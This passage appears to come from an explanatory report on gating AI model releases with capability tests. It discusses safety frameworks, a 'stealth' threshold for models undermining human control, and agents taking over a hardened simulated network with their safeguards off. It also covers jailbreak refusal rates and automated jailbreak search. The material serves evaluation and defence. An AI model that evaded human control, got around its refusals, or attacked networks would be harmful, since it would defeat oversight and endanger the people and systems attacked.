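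Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, sets "critical capability levels" and puts alert thresholds below them. An alert should go off if a model might reach a critical level before the next full assessment. In its tests, the company also tries to use scaffolds and computing budgets like those people will probably use when they build systems with the model.

Google does not repeat the full assessment for every version. After further training, it uses general benchmarks and other information to see whether a model has changed enough to need another. This is a better use of cheap tests than skipping a dangerous-capability evaluation because of a low quiz score, since Google has a fully assessed version to compare against.

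Google's levels also differ in what has to be proved. A model reaches one research level if it "Has been used to accelerate AI development" and progress has sped up substantially as a result, so the acceleration has to happen first. It reaches the stealth level if "we cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control". Inconclusive evidence could therefore place a model at the stealth level but not the research level.

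If a model sets off an alert but Google judges that it is still far from the critical level, the company may change the alert threshold. That can be reasonable if the threshold was badly placed, but moving it after the results come in reduces the protection it offers. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis, criticises the company for relying on internal judgement with limited external accountability.

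### The decisions on GPT-6 Astra and Claude Mythos 5.2

OpenAI changed its assessment of GPT-6 Astra as evidence came in. After preliminary tests, it wrote that "we cannot rule out Critical capability level at this time". This follows the upper-limit rule, because the possibility was enough to prompt a response. On 1 September, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that it now believed the model met the Critical threshold for cyberattacks, the first model it had placed at that level.

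Irregular, a security company that tested GPT-6 Astra, saw the model find and exploit serious flaws in a range of targets. But Irregular reported in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that these abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". If a Critical rating had required such an attack to succeed in Irregular's tests, the model would have stayed below Critical.

The classification required stronger safeguards but did not prevent release. According to OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra had to go through an alignment evaluation that could block even internal use. The company also monitored the model's full transcripts, including its reasoning.

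Whether a threshold is met can depend on what it applies to, as in Anthropic's November decision on Claude Mythos 5.2. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, compares two documents. In the system card, dated 9 November, Anthropic said the model did not meet the threshold for automated AI research, "though this assessment is uncertain". The next day, in an amended prospectus, the company said it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress.

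As Zinner notes, both statements can be true, since one is about a single model and the other is about where Anthropic's research is heading. Testing Mythos 5.2 alone could not have settled the second. Its uncertainty also differs from sampling error, because a bootstrap can't produce an interval for a forecast of models that don't exist yet.

### European and American guidance

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives developers a voluntary way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Developers who sign its safety chapter agree to define acceptable levels of severe risk in advance, to include a safety margin, and to release a model only if its risks are acceptable. They also agree to use state-of-the-art elicitation and, with some exceptions, to have independent outside evaluations. The code leaves the choice of a numerical threshold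 to the developer.

NIST's draft guidance of January 2026 deals mostly with the steps before the decision. It recommends that evaluators define the purpose of a benchmark test, estimate the statistical uncertainty, share enough detail for others to understand the result, and limit their claims accordingly. It sets no pass marks. A developer who followed both documents would still have to decide whether an upper limit of 1% or 10% is good enough.

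### Zero Energy, a case of ruling in

On 1 December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute published results from Zero Energy, its hardest simulated company network so far. The institute had deliberately planted no route into the network, according to *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). The agent started on an attacker's machine with no login details for the company's systems. To succeed, it had to recover the stored, scrambled form of an administrator's password from the research division.

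Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the results:

| Model | Successes | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 runs | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that an infrastructure problem stopped GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run. The model can do the task whether that run is excluded or counted as a failure. The 95% lower limit on its success rate is 76% in the first case and 66% in the second.

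For GPT-6.2 Astra, 12 successes in 12 runs give a lower limit of 78% on the success rate. But all 12 runs were on the same network, so this figure doesn't predict how often the model would break into another one. GPT-5.6 Sol's failures are a useful control because they make it less likely that a fault in the range let every agent through.

The institute also described the test conditions, which *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) summarises. The right-hand column shows how each condition limits the conclusion.

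| Condition | What it means for the claim |
|---|---|
| The models' cyber safeguards were off | The result is about ability, not about what the public version will agree to do |
| Automated protection was running, but no people or AI systems responded to the attack | A security team might have noticed and stopped it |
| A router error let agents reach protected internal services directly | The agents could skip breaking into the outer machines first |
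| Some Windows protections were off, and the software updates dated from before September | Parts of the attack might fail on a fully protected network |
| The network was small, with no cloud services, real users or old systems | Most companies' networks differ, and some would be easier to attack |
| The institute did not try every scaffold, a larger budget or human help | The models may be capable of more |

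The test showed that the models, from the position they reached, could take over a hardened network without human help. Because of the router error, it did not show that they could break in through the outer machines, as the institute had intended. Given only the objective, the agents ran experiments and built their own tools, which comes close to OpenAI's second definition of Critical. The institute said the results support OpenAI's rating of both models. The results also show the limits of Irregular's earlier finding, which came from testing the same model, GPT-6 Astra, against a different target.

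At the median cost, the 12 runs came to roughly $2,000. To rule this capability out with an upper limit of 1% on the success rate, a developer would need 299 failures with no successes, or about $50,000 at the same cost per run. The networks would cost much more. Zero Energy took five months to design, build and secure, and a general claim would need many different networks.

### Can a capability test justify a release?

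One objection to such gates is that a capability test cannot show whether a model is safe to release. A model might score low because of poor elicitation, and one that scores high might still be safe to release with good safeguards. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the risk of misuse depends on "what safeguards its developers put in place, and how they test them".

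Developers can answer part of this objection by testing the safeguards too. OpenAI reports that, on a set of jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals), GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests for forbidden cyber help, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The precision of the 91.5% figure depends on the number of independent requests. With 200 requests, the 95% interval would run from about 87% to 95%, and with 2,000 it would run from about 90% to 93%.

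Even a precise refusal rate can mislead, because attackers choose their prompts. Some jailbreaks work nearly every time and others never do, and attackers share the ones that work. One reliable jailbreak can therefore matter more than the average success rate of a thousand weak ones.

That is a reason to pay people, or build systems, to search for new jailbreaks. In October 2026, Anthropic completed an automated system meant to match or exceed the combined findings of participants in its bug bounty, who earn rewards for reporting jailbreaks. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company compared the system with the participants on the filters that block help with biological weapons. The comparison is good evidence about attackers with similar skills but weaker evidence about a state with a large team, which Anthropic gives as a reason to keep improving its methods.

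**Outside assessors.** In November, OpenAI announced that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would assess its models and safeguards on its premises. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes rules on conflicts of interest and publication. Outsiders have less to gain from reading an unclear result as a pass. But they can still run a weak test, a point Brookings makes in the title of *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026).

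**Staged release.** A developer can release a model to its own staff first, then to a small group of customers, and to everyone only if those stages go well. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes different protections for research, internal use and public release. The early stages also provide data on how often serious incidents occur. If 2,995 monitored sessions contain none, the upper limit on the incident rate is 0.1%, provided that the sessions are independent and the monitor detects every incident. If it detects only half, the limit is 0.2%. Neither limit applies to use by attackers, because staff and trusted customers are unlikely to attack anyone.

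Monitoring can catch problems that no test anticipated, but it adds computing overhead, which Constantin put at about 20% for OpenAI's new system. It often detects harm only after the harm has begun, and it works best when the developer can cut off access. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can no longer monitor use or cut off access, so the release decision has to depend much more on the capability test.

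The objection is right about any model near or above a dangerous threshold. A capability test can still determine how much other evidence the developer needs. Under Google's framework, a model that reaches none of the listed levels poses an acceptable risk of these kinds. Google can release a model that reaches a critical level to the public only after it has judged a safety case, a structured argument that the model's safeguards are good enough. The test matters most at the boundary between those two situations, where an unclear result is also most likely.

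### An example gate

Suppose a company wants to replace the small model behind its coding assistant, which customers use through the company's servers. The company worries that the new model might be worse at programming, and that it might be able to find security flaws and use them to take over servers.

For the capability test, the company sets up 60 servers. Each has a different serious flaw that became public only after the model's training data ended, and an attack written by the company's staff confirms that an agent could exploit it. The company writes this gate before testing:

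| | Static regression test | Agentic capability test |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | The candidate is less than 2 points worse than the current model at answering programming questions | Without human help, the candidate cannot find and exploit an unfamiliar flaw in a server |
| Test | 2,000 unpublished items, which both models answer | 60 servers with five runs each, and ten more servers in reserve |
| Elicitation | The prompts and settings that customers will have | No safeguards, the best available scaffold, security tools, local documentation and 100 million tokens per run |
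| Threshold | The whole 95% paired interval is above −2 points | The one-sided 95% upper limit is below 5% of servers, which takes at least 59 servers and no success |
| Pass | Go on to the capability decision | Release with the usual safeguards |
| Unclear | If the interval includes −2, test once more on 2,000 new items and use only that result, with anything short of a pass counting as a fail | If there is no success but too few servers work, or the agent is still making more progress at the highest budget, release only to verified customers with stricter safeguards |
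| Fail | If the whole interval is below −2, keep the current model | After one success that a person has confirmed, delay release until outside testers have tried to break the stricter safeguards |

The company counts a server as a success if any of its five runs succeeds, so the upper limit applies to servers, not single runs. It also runs ten of the servers at 10 million and 30 million tokens to see whether more compute still helps.

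The gate has known error rates. If the candidate is just as good as the current model and they disagree on 10% of items, it passes the first static test 81% of the time. Allowing a second attempt raises this to 96%, but also raises the probability of passing a candidate that is exactly 2 points worse from 2.5% to about 5%. On the capability test, a model that could take control of 5% of such servers would pass less than 5% of the time, but one that could take control of 1% would pass 55% of the time. The company has to accept that risk or build more servers.

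In the static test, the candidate misses 96 items that the current model gets right, and gets 90 right that the current model misses. The change in score is −0.3 points, with a paired interval from −1.6 to +1.0, so the candidate passes.

In the capability test, the agent takes over none of the servers, but three of them are faulty because the staff's own attack no longer works on them. With the remaining 57 servers, the upper limit is 5.1%, just over the threshold. The company replaces the faulty servers with three from its reserve, as the gate allows, and the agent fails to take over those as well. With 60 servers, the upper limit is 4.9%.

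This would be a pass if the agent had stopped making progress. But on the ten servers tested with several token budgets, it found the flaw on two at 10 million tokens, three at 30 million and six at 100 million. It never exploited one, but it might well have with more tokens, so the result is unclear under the rules.

The company's report should let someone who was not involved check that the decision follows from the gate:

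| Entry | What the report contains |
|---|---|
| Decision | Release to verified customers only, with stricter safeguards |
| Gate | The full text, its date and any changes since then |
| Models | The exact versions of the candidate and the current model, and which safeguards were on in each test |
| Static result | 81.7% against 82.0%; change −0.3 points, 95% paired interval −1.6 to +1.0; pass |
| Capability result | 0 of 60 servers in 300 runs; one-sided 95% upper limit 4.9%; unclear because progress was still rising with the token budget |
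| Elicitation | The scaffold, tools and budgets, and the results at each budget |
| Validity | Three faulty servers replaced; the findings from reading transcripts, including any refusals or signs that the agent recognised the test |
| Limits of the evidence | No test above 100 million tokens, with human help or on other kinds of target |
| Safeguards | The tests of the stricter safeguards, with their own error bars |
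| Responsibility | Who made the decision, who disagreed and why |
| Next step | A capability test at a higher budget, on new servers, before any wider release |
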